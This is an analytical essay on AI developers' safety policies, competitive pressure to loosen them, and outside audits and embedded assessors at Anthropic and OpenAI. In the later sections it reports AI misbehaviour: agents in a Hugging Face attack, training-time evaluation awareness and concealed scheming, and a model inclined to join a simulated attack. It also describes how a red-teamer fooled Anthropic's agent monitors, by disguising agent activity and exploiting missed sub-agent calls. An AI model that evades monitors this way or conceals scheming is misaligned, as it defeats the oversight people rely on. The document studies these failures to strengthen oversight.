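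In version 3.0, Anthropic writes that the situation it fears, in which careful developers pause while careless ones continue, "has not yet arisen", so it was using its general power to rewrite the policy, not invoking the exception. A promise that its maker can rewrite at any time is closer to a statement of intent, but Anthropic had not described the policy that way. In version 2.2, it said it believed the safeguards it required were "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning", although it had not yet written the standard for the higher thresholds. Karnofsky accepts that people could easily get the impression of a binding promise, and that Anthropic is responsible for this.

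On balance, Anthropic kept to its wording but broke an expectation that its own staff had encouraged. The commenter and Karnofsky agree that the promise was unrealistic but disagree about what follows. Karnofsky wants people to judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that a loosened promise is a bad sign. That would be reasonable if outsiders could see the unredacted evidence, but they usually can't, and a record of kept promises is one of the few things they can check.

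Williams and Freund initially opposed the change but came to accept it. They think Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the escape clause when the time came, or drop it openly. They prefer the last because it is honest. But they think Anthropic could have made more promises that don't depend on competitors, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain level. They also worry that companies that modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's will loosen their own commitments without adopting the new reports.

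They also argue that a company which blames a collective problem should push hard for regulation to solve it. Anthropic has since moved in that direction. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for developers to improve their models more slowly. In November he proposed legislation that, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, includes a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

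### OpenAI's exceptions and revisions

The competitor clause in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a narrower trigger than the one in Anthropic's second version, because it applies only after another company has released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also meet four conditions to use the clause, but two of them get easier to meet as competitors get less careful. OpenAI must stay more protective than the other company, which is easy if that company has almost no safeguards. It must also find that adjusting its own requirements doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and if dangerous help is already on sale elsewhere, one more source may add little. If every developer had this clause, the rest could all lower their safeguards to just above those of the most careless company.

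In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that OpenAI was rewriting its whole framework because its models were approaching or reaching the top thresholds, which mostly date from 2023. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by early December. On 1 September it still assessed Astra under the April 2025 framework, and its November account of safeguards at each stage of development doesn't seem to replace that framework.

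A developer knows most about a dangerous ability when one of its models is about to acquire it, so that is a sensible time to improve the rules. It is also when a strict rule is most burdensome to the developer. When the new framework appears, the first rule to compare will be the one requiring OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards.

A company can also weaken its safety process without changing its written framework. OpenAI disputes the Financial Times report that it disbanded its preparedness team, but much of the disagreement is about wording. A spokesperson told Constantin that separate leaders handle cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, and that all of them report to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Financial Times had similarly described senior staff taking over separate risks within existing teams,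 and it has not withdrawn its report. It is still unclear whether any one group below Jain looks at all the risks together, and comparing two versions of the framework would not answer that.

### The competitive logic

Anthropic says in version 3.0 that it made the change because of a collective action problem, in which each company does what is best for itself and all of them end up worse off. Suppose two companies, A and B, each have a model that is too dangerous for their current safeguards. Each can *hold* (wait until its safeguards are ready) or *proceed*. Each pair of numbers shows how much A and B value the outcome, in that order.

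| | B holds | B proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A proceeds** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds, A gets 4 by proceeding and 3 by holding. If B proceeds, A gets 2 by proceeding and 1 by holding. So A does better by proceeding whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both proceed and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

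A promise by only one developer doesn't help. If A promises to hold no matter what, B can proceed and get a payoff of 4. A then gets 1, but would get 2 by breaking its promise. A's managers can foresee this, so they have a reason to rewrite the promise before keeping it leaves them worse off.

A conditional promise can give B a reason to hold. Suppose A promises to hold as long as B does, and an inspector can tell A what B is doing before A has to choose. If B proceeds, A will too, and B gets 2, which is less than the 3 it gets by holding.

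The inspector need not be perfect. Let *p* be the probability that the inspector catches B if it proceeds, and *q* the probability that the inspector wrongly accuses B when it holds. If B proceeds, it gets 2 when caught and 4 when not, or 4 − 2*p* on average. If B holds, it gets 3 when the inspector is right and 1 when A proceeds because of a false alarm, or 3 − 2*q* on average. Holding is better for B when

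3 − 2*q* > 4 − 2*p*, which means *p* − *q* > 1/2.

An inspector who catches 90 per cent of violations and wrongly accuses 10 per cent of honest companies is good enough, but one who catches 60 per cent and wrongly accuses 20 per cent is not. The exact cut-off and the weight of each kind of error depend on the invented payoffs. But false alarms always weaken the arrangement, because an honest company that expects a false accusation has less reason to stay honest.

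One of Anthropic's two remaining promises to delay applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that *all* competitors with similarly powerful models can show that they have contained the risk. Anthropic has no inspector to check this, and Karnofsky points out that a developer can hardly know its rivals' safeguards, or even the abilities of the models they use in-house. The condition also becomes harder to meet as the number of competitors grows. If five competitors each independently have a 90 per cent chance of qualifying, the chance that all five do is 59 per cent.

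Karnofsky doesn't think the prisoner's dilemma describes today's industry, even though the policy he led rests on a collective action problem. He thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would treat any pause as an opportunity. This is consistent with the table, where B gains if A holds alone. His objection is strong if these companies would also rather race than have everyone hold, perhaps because a joint pause would leave them in second place for good. For such a company, the payoff in the top left corner should be below 2 instead of 3. A's threat to proceed would then not deter it, however good the inspector was, and only an outside authority could make it stop.

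An outside authority would change these payoffs. If a fine, a lawsuit or lost customers took more than 1 point from a company that proceeded, holding would become its better choice whatever the other company did. With a penalty of 1.5, for instance, A would get 3 by holding and 2.5 by proceeding if B held, or 1 by holding and 0.5 by proceeding if B proceeded.

The table leaves out everyone who doesn't own or run one of these companies, though a catastrophe would hurt them too. It also treats holding as all or nothing and omits the question of whether the world is safer with a careful company in the lead. Much of the dispute over version 3.0 is about that question. Anthropic argues that if it stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. If so, pausing alone could increase the risk. But the argument fails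 if Anthropic's progress mainly speeds up its competitors, and the policy gives no evidence to show which is the case.

### A lone pause in practice

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported that OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026, while Anthropic saw no need to pause. OpenAI was briefly holding back alone, which provided a partial test of that situation. It later said it had also paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, which put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

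OpenAI could evidently tolerate the pause, since it still launched Astra by early September. The pause also didn't make the company look deluded, which Karnofsky feared would happen to a developer that paused alone. Within weeks, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Altman had discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals, and Amodei called for slower progress the same month. But OpenAI had just had a public accident, so its situation was well outside Karnofsky's grey zone. Its pauses were also partial and mostly short. They show that a developer can stop for weeks after a widely known attack. No developer has tried stopping for a year, which might be necessary when the only evidence is an ambiguous test result.

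### Making rules harder to weaken

Advance notice is one measure that would help even if competitors never cooperated. Anthropic can publish a new version of its policy on the day it takes effect. If it had been required to wait 90 days before loosening a rule, the narrower ASL-3 standard it published on 14 May 2025 would have taken effect on 12 August. When it turned on the ASL-3 protections in May, it would have had to meet the older standard or admit that it didn't.

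Ninety days is a long time to wait for a new rule when models improve this fast. A developer could let stricter rules take effect at once and delay only the looser ones, but it is hard to decide which are which. Anthropic's move from assessments every three months to every six looks looser, but it may have improved the process if its teams did use the time to build better tests.

Someone other than the developer's managers could make that judgement. OpenAI leaves it to company leaders. Anthropic needs its board's approval for changes, which is formally a stronger check, but the board approved version 3.0. Approval also works badly for technical details. According to Anthropic's log, the company stopped having its board approve tests in advance partly because the most accurate tests changed too often. An independent body would be more useful if it approved changes to thresholds and to the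 required levels of protection, and left the choice of tests to the testers.

Publishing the reasons for a rule change is the easiest safeguard, and Anthropic's published reasons have been useful. Without Karnofsky's long essay, outsiders would not know about the pressure on the company's risk assessments. But Anthropic explains some changes less fully than others. Williams and Freund note that it didn't explain why it removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its policy. The log entry for version 3.0, the largest change in the policy's history, is two sentences long and refers readers to a separate announcement. A more useful log would show each loosened rule next to the old version and estimate how much more risk the new one allows. The developer would still be judging itself, but anyone could later check its estimate against what happened.

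None of these devices removes the competitive pressure. They make it slower and more embarrassing to give in to it.

### Thresholds shared by all developers

On 22 November 2026 Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested dealing with the pressure itself through "common limits" that no developer would cross until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached an agreed milestone. Altman and Brockman took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want the limits to loosen as safety methods improve, and developers to show they have enough safeguards before passing each limit.

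Pachocki would base the limits partly on *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training, before developers refine it. The usual form is its logarithm, called the loss:

loss = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ),

where *N* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the test text and each *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better prediction. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and that its models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, these figures mean that the models gave the correct token a typical probability of 37 and 47 per cent. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities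 at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, or about 50 per cent, and doesn't know what they will be.

A limit of this kind has an advantage over most capability thresholds because nobody has to foresee the dangerous ability. It would also catch progress from better methods, not just from bigger computers. Tenobrus of METR, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), thinks this makes it a better basis for pacing than computing power alone. Pachocki published OpenAI's scores even though they help competitors see where the company stands, which gives the proposal some credibility.

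But developers can't yet compare their scores. Each measures its loss on its own private code, as Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, pointed out in a reply on 4 December. They also divide text differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 130, but one divides it into 130 tokens and the other into 200. Their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.65, so the second would appear to have passed a limit of 0.68 while the first would appear far from it. Developers could fix both problems by using the same text and dividing the total loss by the number of letters instead of tokens. They would need a neutral party to keep that text secret, since a model that had trained on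 it would score too well.

Kaplan's other objection is harder to answer. If developers limit only the first stage of training, they will put more effort into the later reinforcement learning stage, and he warns that this may be more dangerous. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. A limit based on perplexity would have treated the two models as equally capable. Pachocki also proposed other measurements, so the objection applies only to a limit based on perplexity alone, but those measurements would bring back the problem of tests that become less useful over time.

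The proposal also lacks the details that would make a conditional promise work. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers respect it, or what would happen to one that didn't. Without an inspector, each company would know what the shared limit requires but not whether the others were respecting it. Kaplan's reply does include outside checks, such as evaluators who work inside the developers' offices.

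## Who checks the process: boards, internal audit and outside assessors

For most of the history of safety frameworks, developers have checked their own compliance. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its safety policy and published a list of lapses. It had finished its latest round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as having it reason step by step before answering. Anthropic judged that every lapse posed minimal risk, and concluded that it needed a better way to track its compliance.

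Outsiders learned of these lapses only because Anthropic chose to list them. They couldn't tell whether the list was complete, and Anthropic itself judged how serious the lapses were. Auditors, directors and outside assessors could check the list and judge the lapses with less of a stake in the result. They differ in what they can see, whom they report to and whether they can stop anything.

### Internal audit

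An internal audit unit works inside a company, checks its controls and reports to the board instead of to the managers it checks. Listed companies, financial firms and public bodies normally have one, and the profession dates from the 1930s. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) note that AI developers already get outside assurance on narrow points, such as a model's hacking skill or the security of an office network. They found little evidence that anyone was checking a developer's governance as a whole, or whether it complied with its own safety framework.

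A chief audit executive would run the internal audit unit. This person lists the company's main risks, proposes which controls to examine over the coming months and takes the plan to the board for approval. In principle the auditors can see any internal information they need, from organisation charts to code. They can't stop a release, but they can report problems to the directors, who have the power to stop it.

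Gomez and colleagues sort the work into three layers.

| Layer | What auditors would examine | How fast findings go out of date | Cost and disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether tests for dangerous abilities reflect real behaviour; whether filters hold under attack | Fast | High |
| System | Access to unreleased models, logging, monitoring, response to incidents | More slowly | Medium |
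| Governance | Who decides on releases, how staff pass warnings upwards, who can override whom | Slowest | Low |

They rate governance findings as the longest-lasting because companies rarely change who has authority over what. That now looks optimistic. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, though some of the changes were minor, and OpenAI reportedly broke up its preparedness team in July. A governance audit probably stays valid longer than a test of a particular model, but a board that relies on last year's audit could be overseeing a process that has since changed.

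A system audit might well have caught the gap in monitoring that led to the Hugging Face attack. The auditor could have found it by comparing a list of the places where agents ran with a list of the places where monitors ran, without having to guess what the models could do. The auditor could also have traced an old alarm from the person who saw it to the person who could stop the run. At OpenAI, the auditor would soon have found that the company's rules did not make clear who that person was.

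How often auditors should check the process is harder to settle. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that a major model appears about every 110 days, so an auditor on the usual annual cycle would examine the process about once every three releases. They suggest auditing different controls at different frequencies, since constant auditing takes time from the engineers working to make the systems safer.

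Staffing involves a similar compromise. Employees already have access to the company's secrets, but their careers depend on the company. An outside firm is more independent, but the company has to show it material that competitors and foreign governments would like to steal. Gomez and colleagues think a mixed team is most promising, with a chief from inside the company and specialists from outside. The chief can decide which specialists see which material, and let them read the most sensitive material in a closed room.

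The AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett has warned that internal audit could clash with release schedules, that few auditors have the technical skills, and that independence is hard to preserve in fast-moving companies led by their founders. Access to the board also does not guarantee action. According to Reuters, OpenAI employees took their security concerns to the board as well as to senior leaders. An auditor's finding should be harder to dismiss than an employee's complaint, because the auditor has tested the control and can test it again, but the directors still have to want to know what the auditor finds.

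### OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's trust

The directors on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions made under the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI said in September 2024 that the committee could also delay a release until safety concerns were addressed.

That is a strong formal power, but the committee can use it only if someone tells it about a problem in time. The warnings before the Hugging Face attack stalled between teams far below board level. The attack also happened during a test of unreleased models, so the power to delay releases would not have prevented it.

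The committee now has a source of information that doesn't pass through OpenAI's managers. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the non-profit research lab Transluce will give the committee its complete findings, including anything OpenAI removes from the public version. If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can take the dispute directly to the committee.

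Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is separate from the board, though it elects some of the directors. Until April 2026, its role in the Responsible Scaling Policy was mostly to hear about decisions and be consulted on changes. According to Anthropic's summary of version 3.2 of the policy, which took effect on 29 April, the Trust may now request an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic must get the Trust's approval for the reviewers it selects and brief the Trust regularly.

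The power to approve reviewers may be the most useful of these. A company under pressure could satisfy a requirement for outside review by choosing a friendly reviewer, and readers would struggle to detect this. The power to request a review matters because the policy rarely requires one. If a future Risk Report rests on a judgement that seems too convenient, the Trust can now ask for a second opinion. Anthropic described such a judgement in February 2026, when it wrote that ruling out one of its research thresholds was "becoming increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like.

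The Trust can't stop a model's release by itself, except when Anthropic relies heavily on a comparison with competitors. Its power over the board's membership could change the company's direction, but too slowly to affect a launch that is a week away.

Both bodies depend on staff to notice problems. In March 2026 Anthropic published an updated policy on reporting breaches of its safety rules and protecting those who report them. The update added reporting channels and let employees ask informally whether something might be a breach. Engineers who are only puzzled by what they have seen, as many were at OpenAI in May and June, may be more willing to ask a question than to make an accusation.

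### What an outside review of a Risk Report involves

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments. For one of the earliest, in 2025, Anthropic gave METR unredacted internal documents, written answers to questions and interviews with key employees. When METR reviewed part of the February 2026 Risk Report, its reviewers read a version containing five passages that the public did not see, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. They also had a draft of Anthropic's internal critique and answers to more than two dozen questions.

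A reviewer with this material can find weak steps in Anthropic's reasoning. Finding facts that Anthropic left out is much harder, because the reviewer starts from the company's account and mostly learns what they think to ask about. The reviewer would probably also miss an omission that nobody at Anthropic had noticed.

### Four levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence an outside audit deserves. They want auditors to check whether a developer's safety claims are true, and to compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

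At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of a particular system. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described this as the highest level reached in current practice and recommended it as the minimum for all frontier AI. At AAL-2, their near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more non-public information, depend less on the company's word and assess risks across the company. At AAL-3, auditors take still less on trust, and at AAL-4 they can rule out the possibility that the company is deceiving them about anything important. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4.

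Suppose a developer claims that its monitors read everything its AI agents do. An auditor near the bottom of the scale might read the developer's description of the monitors and try them on some examples. With more access, the auditor could look through the logs and interview the engineers who maintain them. To rule out deception, the auditor would also have to confirm that the logs are complete and that no other computers are running agents without logs. This last step is very difficult because the auditor has to prove that something doesn't exist while the developer controls most of the evidence.

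Spending more time with a company doesn't automatically earn an audit a higher place on the scale, but every finding eventually goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds and to withdraw it automatically when those conditions change. Auditors could review slow-changing matters such as safety culture periodically, add reviews after a new release or a serious incident, and use automatic monitoring for whatever changes daily.

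Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce are among the paper's many authors, so some of the people who recommended more auditing worked for organisations that now do it. This is a reason to look closely at how much the levels require, though it doesn't weaken the technical argument for them.

### Why assessors want to work inside

Outside evaluators used to receive a nearly finished model shortly before its release and test it through an ordinary remote connection. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Evaluators also cannot tell through a remote connection whether monitors cover all of a model's uses, or what staff do when a monitor raises an alarm.

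*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that problems visible during training can be hidden in the finished model. While OpenAI was training its o3 model to be more capable, the share of cases in which the model openly reasoned that it might be in a test rose from 2 per cent to over 20 per cent. Signs of scheming can also increase during training and then disappear from the written reasoning, either because the model has learned to phrase things innocuously or because it no longer needs to spell them out. Someone who tests only the final version would then have no reason to suspect a problem.

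A developer's own checks can fail in the same way. Charnock and colleagues describe an experimental Anthropic model, nicknamed Hacker-Opus, that was strongly inclined to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's automated alignment tests did not detect severe misalignment in the model, and an assessor who only reran those tests would have missed the problem too. A different test caught it, which is an argument for letting outside assessors design their own.

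They see two further advantages in working on site. Sensitive material can stay on the company's premises, and assessors who already know the systems can start work at once after an accident. But assessors will also come across secrets unrelated to their task and take up busy engineers' time.

### METR at Anthropic

METR carried out the first assessment of this kind in March 2026, in which David Rein spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring of its AI agents. The flaws were surprisingly simple, judging by the details that Charnock and colleagues collect. By changing one setting, Rein could make activity by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, look as if it came from another program. A bug made the monitors miss calls to sub-agents, the helpers to which an agent hands parts of its task. Some basic tricks for deceiving the monitors proved "extremely effective and robust".

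METR's account of the exercise did not mention whether Anthropic's staff responded properly when a monitor raised an alarm. That could be a serious omission, because a monitoring system is only as good as all its stages together. Suppose monitors read 80 per cent of what agents do, flag 90 per cent of the violations they read, and staff stop the agent in time after half of the flags. The share of violations stopped is

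0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.36, or 36 per cent.

An assessor who tested only the monitors' accuracy would report 90 per cent. At OpenAI in June, the first two stages worked but the last one failed.

In September Amodei promised lasting, employee-like access for a team of outside evaluators. The team would check that Anthropic follows its safety practices, report incidents and help assess its training as well as its finished models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun work. The company compares the evaluators to bank examiners who work full-time inside the bank they supervise. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic provides their workspace and equipment.

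Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic also says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Its other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic is in early talks with several more organisations, including Hugging Face.

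METR published its assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research three weeks after the announcement, with most of the key evidence redacted by Anthropic. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know where the gaps are. It also disclosed that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

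The redactions therefore removed the material that another expert might have disagreed with METR about. Anthropic's wish not to help its competitors is reasonable, since a report that speeds them up could make the problem worse. But readers have to trust METR's judgement.

On Brundage and colleagues' scale, METR's position at Anthropic comes closest to AAL-2. The team has deep access and can check the company's statements against its systems. But the November assessment covered only the pace of research, not whether Anthropic follows its safety practices in general. Amodei promised an answer to that question too, and METR will need much longer than three weeks to provide it.

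### OpenAI's four assessors

Altman made a similar promise of employee-like access on 12 September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: METR, Transluce, Apollo Research (which specialises in AI models that scheme against their developers) and Goodfire (which studies what happens inside a model as it works). The terms are much narrower than Altman's promise, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

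Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes OpenAI's description of each assignment. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds details of Apollo's project. In the table, subversion means a model secretly working against its developer's control, and reward hacking means a model earning credit without doing the task as intended.

| Assessor | Main question | Access | What the public will get |
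|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | How risky Anthropic's models and practices are | Six people, employee-like, no fixed end | Risk assessments, with redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models attempt subversion, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months; selected models, training data, monitoring records | Two reports, with redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | What misbehaviour occurs in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model saved during that run, samples of its work, monitoring records | Findings, with redactions |
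| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's alignment tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks; a handful of models, selected tests, many old transcripts | One report, on released models only |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What goes wrong inside models during training | The models' internal workings | Lessons as the work goes on; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitors.

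The most troubling limit for future products is the one on Transluce's report. Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only in-house, but its agreement bars it from publishing anything about such models. Its findings on them will go only to OpenAI and its Safety and Security Committee, so the public will learn from the report only how well OpenAI's tests worked on models already on sale.

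Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversation with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a weekend. Apollo could look for a gap in the logs or ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If it finds nothing and OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and how that limits its conclusions, but not what the engineer said.

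Staff may be reluctant to mention the weekend. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo may talk to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the assessors must inform OpenAI before continuing the conversation. The three dismissed safety employees say some of their colleagues were already afraid to speak. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

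OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how much a redaction affects its conclusions. Transluce will publish a list of the access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. These rights make it harder for OpenAI to misuse confidentiality without anyone noticing, although readers still won't see the withheld evidence.

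OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles OpenAI proposed in September included time to fix problems before publication. Security researchers commonly accept such delays because describing an unfixed vulnerability helps attackers. The case for delay is weaker when a finding is about management, such as staff ignoring an alarm, because nobody could exploit that information while OpenAI rewrote its procedures.

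OpenAI's protocols provide for disclosing conflicts of interest and for cooling-off periods between working for an assessor and working for OpenAI. OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts. Goodfire is the hardest assessor to call independent. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying it for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assignment looks a lot like contract work, which seems right, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The work may well make the models safer, but it isn't much of a check on the company.

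These arrangements mostly fall between AAL-1 and AAL-2. The assessors have deeper access than the old remote tests allowed, especially to training records, but each examines a particular part of OpenAI's technical work. None of the published assignments is mainly about how managers respond to warnings, which is where the process failed before the Hugging Face attack. Even if all four assessors do excellent work, a reader of all their reports may still not know whether OpenAI would now stop a dangerous run.

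No major findings are likely before the new year, because Transluce was due to begin only in early December and Apollo's four months run until about March.

### The White House commitment

In September 2026, developers including Anthropic and OpenAI also made a joint commitment at the White House. Anthropic calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Their pledges include working with independent external auditors or evaluators. Each company is to have a safety team, an auditor and a roadmap for its controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards and a board review are due by 31 January 2027.

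The commitment is voluntary, so a company that misses a date risks embarrassment but no penalty. The dates are useful because they give journalists, employees and legislators something definite to ask about in January. Until then, most companies can say they are still making arrangements.

Companies must choose an auditor a month before the minimum standards are due, so an auditor hired in December may begin without knowing which standards to apply. OpenAI's board may also have little outside evidence to review by its deadline. If Transluce keeps to its schedule, its six weeks will end in mid-January, just in time, but Apollo's two reports could arrive weeks after the deadline.

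OpenAI presents its four assessors as fulfilling this commitment. Mowshowitz finds this plausible, but points out that OpenAI's announcement did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger promise. A company can meet the White House pledge by appointing almost any competent outsider. Employee-like access would have let that outsider also look in places the company had not thought to suggest. In a post that NPR quoted, Tomek Korbak, one of the dismissed employees, called the September promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly.

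### How independent the assessors are

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few people and holds no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

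Ties like these are hard to avoid while the field is so small. Nearly everyone who knows how to test frontier models has worked with, studied with or lived near people who build them, so a rule that excluded them all would leave few competent assessors. It would be more practical to require assessors to disclose their ties and to keep those with the closest ties off the relevant team. METR has been candid about the problem, but assessors may still be slow to suspect engineers who are their friends.

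Critics of auditing also point out that the audited company usually pays the auditor, so auditors who want repeat business have a reason to be lenient. This problem applies less to AI assessors than to accountants. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI beyond computing power, equipment and workspace. In August METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

AI assessors depend on the companies for access. The Hugging Face investigators took no payment from OpenAI, but worry about getting future invitations still affected some of their judgement calls. Brundage and colleagues want alternative ways of paying auditors to be explored urgently, but these would not reduce assessors' dependence on companies for access.

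Fixing the terms of outside assessments in advance might limit a company's control over them. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers and assessors agree on access, independence and legal protection before work begins. The company would then have to give assessors any further information they requested or explain its specific reason for refusing. If the agreement also ran for several years, a company that disliked a report could not simply let it lapse. OpenAI's pilots so far last weeks or months, so the company can easily decline to renew them. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, but they have not settled the details.

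Who sets the scope matters at least as much. OpenAI decides what each assessor examines and whether to grant requests for more. But METR can choose its own priorities within the training run that OpenAI selected, and Transluce can publish refusals. A published refusal is useful evidence, and OpenAI knows that readers will draw their own conclusions if, for example, it refuses to give Transluce the records of hacking evaluations.

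The shortage of assessors is harder to fix by contract. Six people can't monitor a company in which thousands of agents may be running at any moment. The Hugging Face investigation took six days on site instead of the planned two, even though AI tools did much of the reading. Charnock and colleagues want assessments that run continuously and produce detailed public reports at least every quarter. Doing this at four companies, with three specialist teams of six at each, would take 72 assessors. Many qualified candidates already work for the developers, often for much higher pay than a non-profit can offer.

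Assessors also become targets for thieves as they learn more secrets. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys to public models in 2026 and later probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. Such incidents give developers reasonable grounds to keep their most valuable information on their own premises and have assessors work there, but they don't justify limiting whom assessors can talk to.

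OpenAI told critics of its programme that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it wants to help create them. This is partly true. Transluce will describe its working conditions using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group that sets minimum conditions for credible assessments. The standard helps readers see how free an assessor was, but it doesn't define an acceptable level of safety. Without an agreed limit, an assessor who finds that a monitor misses one violation in ten can't say whether the developer has passed.

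Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) offers a way to work without such a limit. The developer makes specific safety claims, and the assessors try to verify or disprove them. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo works this way. One of the claims is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, which a single well-documented attempt would disprove. But the developer can choose claims that are easy to defend, so outsiders would need some say in what it has to claim, just as they would in where it sets its thresholds.

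To get standards that apply to every company, Brundage and colleagues propose a body to audit the auditors. It would be similar to the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after scandals in which auditors had approved false accounts. The body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, so auditors would have more to lose by being too lenient. At present, an auditor that overlooks a problem mainly risks its reputation, while one that offends a developer may lose its access.

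None of the assessors can stop a training run or a release. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, an earlier statement, said that METR had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. METR has taken on a larger role since then without gaining more authority. Charnock and colleagues propose that assessors take serious concerns to a named senior employee, then to the board or a body like Anthropic's Trust, and to the government if these fail to act. The developer would have to publish which recommendations it accepts and report on its progress.

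Public pressure already provides some outside scrutiny of developers. NPR reports that METR's November findings about Anthropic led to calls for new rules on AI that builds more powerful AI. Bills in the US Congress would go further by placing government evaluators inside the companies, which could not remove them for asking unwelcome questions.

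## What other industries found when they regulated the process

The US Department of Agriculture keeps inspectors permanently in the meat and poultry plants it oversees. Since the late 1990s these plants have also had to write and follow their own hazard-control plans, under rules known as HACCP. In 2000 and 2001 the department looked closely at 47 plants and found significant violations of those rules in 44. Forty-two plants had not fully analysed their hazards.

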